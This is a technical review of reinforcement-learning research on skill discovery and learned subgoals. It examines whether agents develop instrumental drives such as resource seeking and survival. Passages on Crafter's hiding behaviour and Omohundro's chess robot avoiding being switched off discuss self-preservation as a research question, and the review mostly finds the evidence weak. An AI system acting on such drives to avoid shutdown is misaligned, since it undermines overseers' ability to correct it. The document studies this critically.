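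Eysenbach and colleagues then used three simulated robots that later researchers adopted or compared with. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards, flip and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk, but only in curves. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000 on the standard hopping task without receiving its reward during training. Agents trained directly on that task usually score 1,000 to 3,000. Other hopper skills fell over immediately, even though a fall ends the episode and prevents any further reward.

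Later tests of DIAYN gave less impressive results. Park and colleagues trained the ant with codes of continuous numbers instead of a fixed list, and it learned to hold different postures without going anywhere. Using five numbers per code instead of two didn't solve the problem. Researchers had often avoided this problem by letting the discriminator see only the robot's x and y coordinates. In effect, the designer then tells the robot to travel, because its skills must differ in where they take it.

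### Stable gaits and long distances

The next change was to reward skills for having predictable effects. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (DADS), replaced the discriminator with a model that predicts the next state s′ from the current state and the skill code. The reward is

r = log [q(s′ | s, z) / average of q(s′ | s, zᵢ)]

where the average is over randomly drawn codes zᵢ. If the model gives the next state a probability of 0.8 under the current skill but only 0.1 on average, the reward is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the landing after a flip has a probability of 0.1 under every skill, the reward is zero.

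With this reward, the half-cheetah learned several ways of running, but flipping was less rewarding because landings are hard to predict. The ant rarely turned over, and a simulated humanoid found stable ways of walking. The designers hadn't directly rewarded staying upright, but the formula favoured it. Lying still would also be predictable, but skills that all lay still in the same way would earn no reward.

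Predictable skills were also easier to combine. Sharma and colleagues trained a controller to steer the ant to goals by choosing among its skills. Although both methods had used the x and y coordinates, the controller succeeded with DADS skills but not with DIAYN skills. Each DIAYN skill followed very different paths each time it was used. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapted DADS to learn from less experience. With this version, a real four-legged robot with 12 degrees of freedom learned various ways of moving without rewards or demonstrations.

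DADS can still pay the full reward for small movements. Park, Choi and colleagues' method, LSD, makes the reward depend on distance:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, with ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

The learned function φ maps each state to a point in the same space as the skill codes. The reward is higher if this point moves further in the direction of the code. The constraint keeps the point from moving further than the state changes. If the code has length 1, a change of 0.1 in the state can therefore give a reward of at most 0.1, while a change of 10 can give up to 10. A small pose change can no longer produce as much reward as a long run.

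The ant learned to travel far from its starting point in almost every direction, without any hint to focus on its location. It went farther than ants trained with DIAYN or DADS that were given such hints. The humanoid learned to walk and run in many directions. With 16 separate codes instead of continuous ones, the ant learned five ways of travelling, six ways of rotating, three poses and two flips.

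LSD needs a meaningful distance between states, which camera images don't provide, because two images can differ in thousands of pixels even when the robot has barely moved. METRA, which Park, Rybkin and Levine presented in 2024, keeps the same reward but measures distance by the number of steps between states. The constraint becomes ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 whenever s′ comes directly after s. Two places on opposite sides of a wall can then be far apart, because the agent has to walk around it. With METRA, simulated four-legged and humanoid robots learned to travel in many directions from camera images.

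### From the robot's body to objects

VIC had already produced skills that moved objects, although only in a small grid. The agent had 15 actions in a 6 × 6 world with three pushable blocks. It first learned to go to different cells, and later to push the blocks as well. It reached about 1,200 distinguishable end states. The world has only 36 cells, so most of these end states must differ in where the blocks were.

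Learning to move objects was harder for simulated robot arms. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained an arm that could push an object around a table. With DIAYN and LSD, the arm learned to move its gripper in different directions but not to interact with the object. It could earn the available reward through its own movements, so the reward gave it no incentive to learn the harder skill of pushing the object.

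In their earlier paper, Park, Choi and colleagues reported that a robot arm trained with LSD learned to push, slide and pick up objects. It learned to do this because the researchers had applied LSD's objective only to the object's state, not the arm's.

The 2023 method, CSD, doesn't need to know which part of the state describes the object. It trains a model to predict the next state under the current skills, and replaces LSD's distance with

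d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s′ − μ)

where μ is the predicted next state and Σ describes how much the actual one usually varies around it. Suppose the gripper's position usually varies by 5 cm and the object's by 0.5 cm. A 5 cm departure from the prediction then counts as (5/5)² = 1 for the gripper but (5/0.5)² = 100 for the object. As the arm gets better at moving the object, such movements become more common and their distance shrinks, so the reward shifts towards changes that are still rare.

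With CSD, the arm learned to move the object in different directions. This is better evidence than the LSD results because nobody had specified that the object mattered. But the objective rewarded changes that were hard to make, and moving the object was one of them, so the result doesn't show that the arm learned to move it because doing so would help with later goals.

### Comparisons with plain exploration

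Learning skills doesn't always prepare an agent better than rewarding it for visiting new states. Eysenbach and colleagues compared DIAYN with VIME, a method that trains one policy to explore. In each of three tests (running, jumping and moving away from the start), some DIAYN skills did well and VIME did poorly. The comparison favours DIAYN because its best skill can be picked for each test, while VIME has only one policy.

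Later comparisons were less favourable to DIAYN. Laskin and colleagues' Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (2021) lets agents practise without task rewards and then tests how quickly they learn new tasks. Several exploration methods did better on it than DIAYN. In 2022, the same group's skill method, CIC, outperformed those methods, but it includes an explicit reward for covering many different states, so its success doesn't show that distinguishable skills are enough.

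*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also combines the two ideas. Its method, SD3, estimates how often each skill visits each state and rewards a skill for visiting states that the others rarely visit. The simplest version of this reward is equivalent to mutual information and has the same weakness, because each skill can earn the maximum by staying in a single state that no other skill visits. SD3 therefore also rewards a skill for visiting states that are new to it. In the paper's maze, DIAYN and DADS produced distinguishable paths but hadn't reached the right-hand side after 250,000 steps. SD3 outperformed earlier methods on tasks from the 2021 benchmark.

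### Decision points

Skill learning can also help an agent explore by showing which states are important. In 2020, Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *IR-VIC*, looked for states where a policy needs to know which skill it is using. They subtracted a penalty from VIC's objective:

objective = VIC's objective − β Σ I(Z; Aₜ | Sₜ)

The penalty measures how much the policy's action Aₜ depends on the skill code Z given the state Sₜ, summed over all steps of a trajectory. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty.

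Suppose an agent has four equally likely skills, each identified by a code, and starts at one end of a corridor that leads to a junction with four exits. If each skill takes a different exit, the final state gives 2 bits of information about the code. Modhe and colleagues proved that the policy must use at least as much information about the code on the way as the final state gives. The agent can walk down the corridor without using the code, so a policy that uses the code as little as possible uses both bits at the junction, which makes the junction a decision point. If β, the weight on the penalty for using the code, is too high, the agent may learn no options because the penalty exceeds the reward from using the code.

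Modhe and colleagues found decision points in one world with two rooms, then used them to help agents reach goals in new worlds. The agents received a novelty bonus multiplied by the amount of skill information the policy had needed in similar situations. The other bonuses in the comparison also depended on novelty. Success rates were:

| Exploration bonus | Five small rooms | Six large rooms |
|---|---|---|
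| Decision points | 99.4% | 92.9% |
| Novelty only | 99.7% | 86.8% |
| Extra bonus for corners and doorways | – | 85.9% |
| Skill information measured with DIAYN | 95.4% | 0.1% |

Decision points helped only in the large rooms, where novelty alone already worked fairly well. More surprisingly, rewarding agents for going to corners and doorways gave no advantage over novelty alone, so decision points can be useful in a way that simple lists of bottlenecks and corners don't capture. However, agents are still told to use decision points as subgoals.

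### What the geometric result guarantees

In 2021, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine used geometry to study how well these skills prepare an agent for unknown tasks. They represented each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time the agent spends in each state. The points for all possible policies form a shape with flat sides and corners. For any reward function that depends only on the state, at least one corner represents an optimal policy.

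If training maximises mutual information exactly, every skill it learns is at a corner and is therefore optimal for at least one reward function. But the set of skills may leave out other corners, including policies that are optimal for important tasks.

For example, suppose an agent in a world with three rooms can follow any of four policies or a mixture of them:

| Policy | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
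|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| D | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Mutual information is highest when the agent uses A, B and C equally often and never uses D. On average it then spends a third of its time in each room. A, B and C each differ from this average by 0.66 bits, while D differs by only 0.58, so using D would lower the mutual information. But if room 3 contains a hazard and the other rooms are equally good, D is the best policy, and the agent has learned only A, B and C, none of which avoids the hazard.

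The geometric result does guarantee that the average of the skills' behaviour is the best starting point for a worst-case reward. In this setting, an opponent sees the agent's initial behaviour and then chooses the reward function that is worst for the agent. The agent can adapt, but it receives a penalty that depends on how far its new behaviour differs from its initial behaviour. Ji and colleagues' bound instead concerns the average over random rewards.

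Neither guarantee means that a particular skill helps with many goals. A skill can be at a corner because it is optimal for a single unusual reward function. The geometric result also assumes that training finds the exact maximum, which may not happen with neural networks in complex worlds.

### How guidance changes what robots learn

Robots with more joints have more ways to be different without doing anything useful. Much recent work therefore adds some guidance about which behaviours to look for:

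- **Reference motions:** One method from 2026 organises the skill codes around recorded movements, so the robot's skills largely depend on which recordings the designers choose.
- **Language:** A 2025 method uses a language model to describe states, and favours skills whose descriptions have different meanings.
- **Symmetry:** In 2025, Cathomen and colleagues used the symmetry of a four-legged robot's body to structure its skills. They also chose how to divide the state into parts, and tested the resulting skills on a real robot.
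- **Task rewards:** *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) used DIAYN and METRA to help robots explore while they learned to leap and climb. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) also trained DIAYN's reward together with a task reward.

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, use competitive games to guide skill discovery. Two simulated ants try to push each other out of an arena or touch each other's bodies with a front leg. Two robot arms play air hockey, and two humanoids box. Every ten steps, a high-level policy picks one of five or six skills, and a low-level policy carries it out. The high-level policy receives only the game reward, while the low-level policy also receives a small reward for making its skills distinguishable. Both train against earlier versions of themselves.

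The ants learned to turn, travel and push. The humanoids learned to walk, punch and raise their arms in a guard. Each air hockey skill moved the arm to one part of the table and kept it there, but switching quickly between skills produced strikes.

Rho and colleagues argue that mutual information mainly assigns codes to behaviours, while something else determines which behaviours emerge. In their account of earlier methods, random actions produce the variety in DIAYN and the discriminator sorts it into skills, while methods that imitate recordings get their behaviour from the recordings.

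The comparison used one AI model to describe a video of each skill and another to measure how much the descriptions differed in meaning. Game-guided skills scored about twice as high as those from the best of DIAYN, DADS and METRA on the ant and humanoid, and 28% higher on the robot arm. But the score partly measures whether a behaviour looks useful. For example, a model could label an ant's skill meaningless if it couldn't name a task for that skill, and any pair that included a meaningless skill scored zero.

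A stronger result came from five people, two of them authors, who used the skills for new tasks. They steered the ant through a maze, made it push a cube, and steered the humanoid through another maze. They chose among the existing skills without training the robots further, and on average succeeded in at least 84% of attempts at each task. The ant had learned its skills in the pushing game, which had no walls or cubes, so its skills were useful well beyond that game.

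The earlier methods support Rho and colleagues' argument that distinguishability isn't enough. The ant began to travel when designers showed the discriminator only the ant's location, or when they rewarded distance. CSD complicates the argument because it got a robot arm to move an object without recordings, language or a task. Guidance can therefore come from the formula itself, and changing how distance is measured may influence the result as much as supplying examples.

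Some of the game skills resemble the drives that instrumental convergence predicts, such as the humanoid's guard, which protects it from damage. The boxing reward subtracts points for damage received and so directly encourages this protection, which makes the guard only weak evidence that agents protect themselves when pursuing other goals.

### Why the absence of resource seeking says little

The clearest benefit of these skills is that together they help with many goals. An ant that can run in every direction can reach almost any point on open ground. Park and colleagues showed that LSD's ant could follow a series of goals without further training, by repeatedly choosing the code that pointed towards the next one. This supports the usefulness of a varied set of skills, but not of any particular place, since running north is of little use to an agent whose goal is in the south.

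The rewards also don't generally favour preserving the agent's future choices. DIAYN's constant term encourages survival where an episode can end early, and DADS favours stable movement, but neither method rewards the agent for what it could do after a skill ends. In VIC's block world, the agent might push a block into a corner and be unable to get it out. This would limit how the blocks could be arranged later, but the reward depends only on where they are at the end of the episode.

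The experiments give almost no information about whether agents seek resources. The ant, half-cheetah and humanoid usually move over ground with nothing to pick up. The hopper's episode restarts when it falls, so it can't suffer a lasting loss or keep any gains. Even an agent with a strong tendency to collect resources would not do so in such a world.

Some experiments did include objects. VIC's agent pushed blocks, LSD's arm moved objects when the designers made it attend to them, and CSD's arm moved them without that help. The air hockey arms hit a puck because the game rewarded goals. None of these objects worked like a key or a tool that lets the agent do new things elsewhere, so moving them isn't evidence of acquiring a resource.

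Adding a key would not settle the question. In the earlier example with a locked room, an agent that starts at the door without the key has seven possible end states and holds the key in five of them, so a method that learned one skill for each end state would learn five skills that take the key. If the key opened nothing, the agent would hold it in three of five end states. Most skills would still take the key, because having it makes the end states easier to tell apart. Only the increase from 60% to 71% of skills would reflect the key's use.

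## Options learned from the task reward, and subgoals inside trained networks

When an agent is rewarded only for its task, nobody specifies the subgoals it develops. Researchers have looked for these subgoals where learned options stop, in the goals that one part of an agent sets for another, and inside networks that have no explicit options. Most of the subgoals they found were steps of the given task. A few agents gathered materials or hid from danger, but the task directly rewarded much of this behaviour.

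### How the option-critic learns when to stop

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) used the task reward to train every part of a set of options: a policy for each option, the probability that each option stops in each state, and a top-level policy that picks the next option. The designer chooses only the number of options, and no option has a subgoal or a reward of its own.

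Suppose the agent arrives in state s while running option o. Its expected return is

U = (1 − β) · Q(s, o) + β · V(s)

Here β is the probability that o stops in s, Q(s, o) is the value of continuing with o, and V(s) is the value of choosing an option again. A small increase in β changes U in proportion to V(s) − Q(s, o). Training therefore makes an option more likely to stop where choosing again is worth more than continuing, and less likely where it is worth less. For example, if walking on past a junction is worth 0.7 and choosing again is worth 0.9, β rises at the junction. The difference Q(s, o) − V(s), which is −0.2 in this example, is the option's advantage. The full result, the termination gradient theorem, also gives more weight to states where the agent often arrives with that option.

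Bacon and colleagues tested the method in the four-room world. The goal was in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random place in the lower right room. The agent learned about as fast as agents without options, and it recovered faster when the goal moved. Its options were most likely to stop near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways mattered. But one of those doorways had been the goal, which weakens the evidence that the method finds doorways on its own.

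The method also learned eight options in each of four Atari games, and in three of them it outscored DQN, an earlier agent without options. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, an agent with only two options used one to go up and the other to go down, neither of which gains the submarine anything lasting.

### Why options shrink, or one takes over

In the Atari games, Bacon and colleagues noticed that options tended to get shorter during training. They expected this, because an agent can play optimally by choosing a new action at every step. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives the same explanation for why options trained on the task reward eventually tend to disappear.

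Errors in the value estimates make the problem worse. Suppose two options are both worth exactly 10 in some state, but each estimate is randomly 0.1 too high or too low. When the agent chooses afresh, it takes the option with the higher estimate. There are four equally likely cases:

| Estimate for the current option | Estimate for the other option | Advantage of the current option |
|---|---|---|
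| 10.1 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 9.9 | 10.1 | −0.2 |
| 9.9 | 9.9 | 0 |

The advantage is never positive and averages −0.05. The errors can therefore only raise the stopping probability, even though the agent gains nothing by switching. If this happens in every state, both options end up lasting one step.

A different form of collapse occurs when one option is better everywhere. Suppose one option is worth 10 and another 8, and the top-level policy picks the better one 90% of the time so that it still tries the other. Choosing again is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8 on average. The better option has an advantage of 0.2 over choosing again, so it learns never to stop. The worse option has an advantage of −1.8, so it learns to stop at once. The better option then gets nearly all the training, which can widen the gap. The task reward does not prevent this, because a single option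 can contain the best policy for the whole task.

In practice, options often collapsed to a single step. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, measured stopping probabilities in Atari games and found that they quickly rose to 100% unless something was done to prevent it.

### Charging the agent for switching

Harb and colleagues' remedy was a deliberation cost, η, a penalty the agent receives whenever it switches options. Longer options spread this penalty over more steps. With a discount rate of 0.99, it comes to about 0.11η per step for an option that continues with probability 0.9 after each step, compared with η per step for a one-step option. The termination gradient adds η to the advantage, so an option learns to stop only when it is worse than the alternatives by more than η. Bacon and colleagues had already used a similar margin of 0.01 in their Atari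 experiments.

In Amidar, a game in which the player tries to cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the agent with a deliberation cost stayed with one option for long stretches and switched at certain intersections. The example with two equal options suggests why. If η is 0.1, the average push in a corridor rises from −0.05 to +0.05, so the option continues. At an intersection where another option is better by 0.5, the push is still strongly negative, so the option stops.

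The cost expresses the designer's preference for long options but doesn't specify where they should stop, so the designer only partly specified the intersections as subgoals. Like doorways, intersections are on the way to many places, but reaching one usually gives the agent little additional power.

The results depended heavily on the size of the cost and on whether the agent also took the cost of later switches into account:

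| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.020, immediate switch only | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.030, immediate switch only | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| 0.005, later switches included | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| 0.025, later switches included | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |

The right deliberation cost also depends on the game, because a cost of 0.02 matters less when rewards are large. In *The Termination Critic*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) tested options with a deliberation cost in the four-room world and found that they still tended to stop everywhere or nowhere. The example above shows how this can happen, since in a state where both options are equally good, an option always stops if the cost is below 0.05 and never stops if it is above.

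### Rewarding predictable endings

Harutyunyan and colleagues instead trained the stopping rule on a separate objective that ignores the task reward. Each option's policy still learns from the task, but its stopping rule learns to make the final state predictable by minimising

H(X | o)

This is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the state X in which option o stops. It is 0 bits if the option always stops in the same state.

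In the four-room world, the goal moved among eight places every 20 episodes. Only the top-level policy, not the options, could use the goal's location. The new method produced options that mostly stopped in small, distinct areas, and its agent learned faster than one with a deliberation cost. In a separate test, sets of options with more predictable endings generally led to faster planning across all possible goals.

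This objective constrains where an option ends more than a switching cost does, but it doesn't distinguish useful places from useless ones. An option that always ends in a pit and one that always ends in a doorway both get a perfect score of 0 bits. In a small example, Harutyunyan and colleagues found that their algorithm favoured ending an option in the states it visited most. The task reward can therefore influence the endings indirectly, by determining where the option's policy goes.

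*Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) replaces predictability with diversity, so the designer prefers options that end in different places. It points out that the earlier objective makes options robust to changes in the reward, because the objective doesn't depend on the values of states. This helps an engineer who wants to reuse options, but the less an option's ending depends on the reward, the less we can infer from it about what the reward led the agent to seek.

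Researchers still use the option-critic as a starting point. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), for example, builds on the original termination gradient. In the survey mentioned earlier, Klissarov and colleagues argue that finding a hierarchy takes computation and experience, so the hierarchy must later save the agent enough to justify finding it.

### Managers that set goals for workers

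In other systems, the designer avoids one-step collapse by fixing how long each goal lasts. A manager network sets a goal every few steps, and a worker network chooses the actions and receives its own reward for pursuing that goal. The manager learns which goals to set from the task reward.

In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a manager sets goals for a worker, and each goal is a direction in a space of learned features. Training moves the manager's goal towards the direction in which the features changed over the next ten steps if the agent does better than expected, and away from it if the agent does worse. The worker receives the task reward plus a reward for moving in the chosen direction.

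The researchers studied these goals in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player's first reward comes from picking up a key. For each step, they found the later frame that best matched the manager's goal, then counted how often each frame was the best match. The most common frames were useful waypoints on the way to the key. Two were roughly at the ladder and the key, which researchers had specified by hand as subgoals in an earlier system. The agent solved the first room in fewer than 200 million training steps, while a network without a manager needed more than 300 million.

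The ladder is a subgoal the agent was not given, since reaching it earns no reward. It is useful here because it leads to the key, which the game directly rewards the agent for picking up. The result shows that a manager can work backwards from a reward to an earlier step, but not that the agent would seek a key if keys earned no points.

In Seaquest, the researchers held individual manager goals fixed, and under one of them the worker swam the submarine up for air. An agent that refills its oxygen can keep playing, so this looks like a survival subgoal. But the option-critic also learned an option for going up in this game, and a fixed goal of moving up would produce much the same behavior whether or not the manager had set it to get oxygen.

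### Goals decoded into pictures

Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, made a manager's goals easier to inspect. Their system, Director, learns a model of its world from images. Every eight steps, the manager chooses a goal in the model's internal code, which the model can turn back into a picture. The worker earns reward only for reaching that goal. The manager maximises the task reward (weight 1) plus a bonus for novelty (weight 0.1).

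In a maze, the manager of a four-legged robot first set as its goal a view of a purple wall in the middle, then the reward object, and then the wall behind it, which led the robot to step onto the object. The manager set fewer intermediate goals as the worker learned to reach distant ones. In another maze, where the agent jumps to a random place after collecting each reward, the manager's goal was the animation that accompanies the jump, which is little more than a picture of being rewarded. For a walking robot, the manager chose a forward-leaning pose with both feet off the ground.

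The clearest examples of resources as subgoals came from Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. The manager's pictures showed more wood and stone in the inventory, and then wooden tools. The manager also directed the worker to a cave to find stone and coal, and at night to a small cave or an island where it could hide from monsters.

Crafter's scoring explains much of this. The agent earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode, such as collecting materials and making tools (Hafner, 2021, *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*). It also loses 0.1 points for each health point it loses and gains 0.1 for each one it recovers.

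| Manager's goal | Does the task reward it directly? | Does the agent gain a resource? |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder in Montezuma's Revenge | No | No |
| Key in Montezuma's Revenge | Yes | Yes |
| Wall in the robot maze | No | No |
| Wood and stone in Crafter | Only the first piece of each | Yes |
| Wooden tools in Crafter | Only the first of each kind | Yes |
| Hiding place in Crafter | Only through health points | No, but it helps the agent survive |

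Extra wood is the best evidence here of an agent pursuing a resource it wasn't told to collect. A second piece earns no direct reward, but the agent needs materials to make tools and unlock later achievements. But most of those achievements require materials, so the result is weak evidence about agents with other goals.

The manager may have learned to hide so that the agent survives to unlock more achievements, or only to avoid the small penalties for losing health. Losing all nine health points reduces the reward by 0.9 in total, less than a single new achievement adds, and death has no further penalty. Achievements still to be unlocked therefore give an agent a larger reason to survive than the health penalty does. This is the same kind of reason that Omohundro's chess robot has to avoid being switched off. The pictures don't show which reward mattered, but a version of the game with no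 health penalty could separate the two.

The pictures also don't show which parts of a state matter, because the manager has to choose a complete state and can't mark the relevant parts. If a picture shows a cave and a full inventory, one of them may be incidental.

### Better subgoals or better exploration?

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether faster learning in agents with managers means that their subgoals are valuable steps towards the task. It used HIRO, a manager and worker system from 2018. HIRO's manager picks a target every ten steps, and the worker gets more reward the closer it comes to that target. Here the targets were positions relative to a four-legged robot, so the manager could direct the robot to a place but not to obtain an object.

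The robot's four tasks were to cross a maze, push a block out of its way, push a block to a target, and push a block through a maze to a target. HIRO did well on these tasks, while ordinary agents without a manager made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues then trained an ordinary agent with 30% of its training data taken from HIRO's experience. With rewards summed over three steps, this agent performed about as well as HIRO on three of the tasks and slightly worse at crossing the maze. An agent can therefore learn the tasks without a manager if it has good experience to learn from.

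They also built two simpler systems to gather that experience:

- **Random goals:** One agent learned the task while another learned to reach randomly chosen positions, and the system switched between them at random.
- **Several agents:** Five agents all learned the task, and the system switched among them at random.

Each system matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. The system with random goals did worse only when the robot had to push a block through a maze, and the group of five agents did worse only when the robot had to push a block out of its way. Both systems usually did better when each agent stayed in control for several steps. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of HIRO's advantage came from better exploration. The earlier options that ended in corners were also useful because they improved exploration.

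Director's results fit this explanation but don't show that it is correct. In one set of tasks, an agent earned a reward only after stepping on all the coloured pads in the right order. An agent with a novelty bonus but no manager struggled with five pads and failed with six, while Director solved both. The novelty bonus therefore can't account for the whole difference. But Director also explores by pursuing one goal for several steps, the kind of exploration that Nachum and colleagues found important. Their tests covered only a few tasks and didn't examine whether subgoals help when an agent moves on to new tasks.

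### Subgoals in networks without options

A network may also represent subgoals without having a manager or a stopping rule. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) looks for subgoals in networks trained to predict the next action of expert agents. The experts visited coloured locations in a required order, either in a grid world or by controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained their observations and actions, but no rewards and no labels showing which location they were heading to.

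The researchers first used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. In a six-layer network trained on the grid world, the probes could identify the expert's current subgoal. They became more accurate as the expert's moves gave more evidence of where it was going. Accuracy also rose from layer to layer until about the fourth, and stayed high through the last.

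A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Kobayashi and colleagues also intervened in the activity. For each subgoal they trained a matrix U and changed the activity e at one layer to

e + Ue

Turning on the matrix for a location made the agent go there, with no change to the network. When several matrices were turned on in the right order, the agent solved tasks with longer sequences and new combinations of locations at a high success rate. The intervention worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still decode the subgoal near the end. These results are strong evidence that the network can use these representations to guide many actions in a row.

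They then trained a second network, the metacontroller, to find such interventions without labels. At each step it mixes a new control code with the previous one:

new code = β × proposed code + (1 − β) × previous code

The agent continues with its current behaviour when β is near 0 and switches when β is near 1. The metacontroller learned to switch almost exactly when the expert's subgoal changed. Harb and colleagues' method explicitly penalised switching, whereas the metacontroller's training penalised how much information the codes carried, which also encouraged it to switch rarely. So the designers' preference for simple behaviour mattered here too, although a wide range of penalties gave the same result.

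Training both networks together, instead of keeping the first one fixed, brought back option collapse. For most settings, the metacontroller switched once at the start and never again.

The discovered behaviours also helped with reinforcement learning. In the new tasks, an agent earned a reward only after visiting the whole sequence correctly, which the original network did by chance about once in a million attempts. An agent that learned to choose among the metacontroller's codes reached a high success rate. Neither standard training of the original network nor an earlier hierarchical method succeeded within a million episodes.

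Nobody labelled these subgoals for the network, but the researchers had set them for the experts, and the network learned them by imitating the experts. A blue square is a subgoal only in tasks that require visiting it, and an agent gains nothing lasting by reaching it. The worlds contained walls and coloured locations but nothing to collect, so the experiment couldn't have found a preference for resources.

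Studies of Sokoban bear more directly on the pursuit claim because their networks were trained directly on reward. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. Kobayashi and colleagues describe two studies in which networks trained on the game developed multi-step planning routines. A good plan avoids getting a box stuck in a corner, which keeps the puzzle solvable. This is a limited form of keeping options open, because the moves it preserves all serve the puzzle's one goal.

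## Game worlds with keys, tools and lives: resources and survival as subgoals

Most of the worlds described so far give an agent little to gain or lose. Video games with keys, tools and lives are a fairer test of whether agents seek resources, because a key can open a door later and losing a life can end the game. Agents in such games have learned picking up keys as a subgoal, and some have learned to stay alive without being rewarded for it. But agents also learned useless subgoals, and some spent resources they should have saved.

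### From a spike in novelty to a subgoal

An agent can rarely reuse a subgoal that requires it to recreate a whole scene. Suppose it once saw an open door when its score was 400, and its subgoal is to match that picture exactly. Once the score changes, opening the door no longer achieves the subgoal. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) presents a method that identifies which parts of a scene made it interesting and ignores the rest.

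The method relies on a neural network that estimates the novelty of a state as roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has seen similar states. Şimşek and Barto used almost the same formula to find doorways in 2004. After each stretch of exploration, the agent checks whether its most novel state scored more than one standard deviation above the running average. If so, it compares that state with dull ones from the same stretch:

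Δ = f(novel state) − average of f(dull states)

Here f is the estimated novelty. To find which objects account for Δ, the agent replaces each object in turn with what the dull state showed and re-estimates the novelty. Suppose a scene with an open door has a novelty of 1. If closing the door in the picture lowers this to 0.2, but moving the agent's figure lowers it only to 0.95, the door accounts for most of Δ. The method keeps every object whose replacement lowers the novelty by more than 0.1, so the new subgoal is an open door, wherever the agent stands.

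This works only if each object adds to the novelty roughly independently, which isn't true in Montezuma's Revenge. For that game, Bagaria and colleagues used an existing image model to outline the objects and then approximated each object's Shapley value. An object's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the novelty, averaged over all possible orders of adding the objects to the scene.

The subgoal is then a test that depends only on the chosen objects, and the agent learns an option for passing it. The agent uses its options to reach promising places and explores from there, which produces new spikes and new subgoals.

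Bagaria and colleagues ran the method with five random seeds in each of three games, which the agents saw only as images:

- In KeyCorridor, the agent searches several rooms for a key and unlocks a door.
- VisualTaxi is a 10 × 10 version of Taxi with eight possible destinations.
- Montezuma's Revenge has rooms full of traps and enemies, with keys, a sword and other objects to collect.

In all three games, the new method had a higher average score than a standard agent, an agent with a novelty bonus but no options, and a version of the method whose subgoals matched every pixel of the picture. The every-pixel version did better than the novelty bonus alone only in KeyCorridor. In a further test in Montezuma's Revenge, both versions built their subgoals from the same set of novel states. The agent with selective subgoals scored about 1,100, and the one with every-pixel subgoals scored 0.

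### The subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge

The number of subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge grew quickly at first and began to level off at around 200. Bagaria and colleagues describe several kinds:

| Subgoal | Does the agent gain a resource? |
|---|---|
| Entering a particular room | No |
| Reaching a certain region of the screen, in any room | No |
| Holding the sword near the skulls | Yes, the sword |
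| Picking up a key with exactly one life left | Yes, the key |
| A moving enemy's position | No, and the agent can't control it |

Two of these five kinds involve a resource. The five are only examples, so they don't show how common resources were among the 200 subgoals.

The subgoal with the key also includes a number of lives, and an agent with several lives left has to lose some of them to reach it. Pursuing this subgoal could therefore mean giving up one resource to get another, even though a key is just as useful to an agent with three lives. The number of lives probably became part of the subgoal because the method looks for novelty and this combination was new.

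The typical subgoal was nevertheless quite general, as tests succeeded in a median of 71.4 states. The test for a region of the screen succeeded in rooms with different layouts and enemies. But a subgoal whose test succeeds in many states isn't necessarily useful for many goals, since an agent often passes through the same part of the screen whether or not being there helps it.

The agent was told to look for novelty, not for keys or swords, but two features of the experiment made such subgoals more likely. First, the image-processing tools pick out objects, so a key can become part of a subgoal more easily than a change with no outline. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Second, the game's own reward, which in Montezuma's Revenge includes points for picking up a key, influenced which options the agent chose and how it explored.

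KeyCorridor is a cleaner case, because its only reward comes at the end of the task. One subgoal was for the agent to be in a certain location with the yellow door open. The open door is a resource, since it stays open and makes the next room reachable. Another subgoal was to be in a certain room while the key was in the hallway. A third was to enter the locked room. The agent needs the key to get in, but this subgoal didn't specify where the key should be.

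### How curiosity can keep an agent alive

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. A network predicted what would happen after each action, and the agent's reward was the size of the network's error:

r = ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The features are a numerical summary of the next image. The reward is high where the agent can't yet predict what will happen and shrinks as the network learns.

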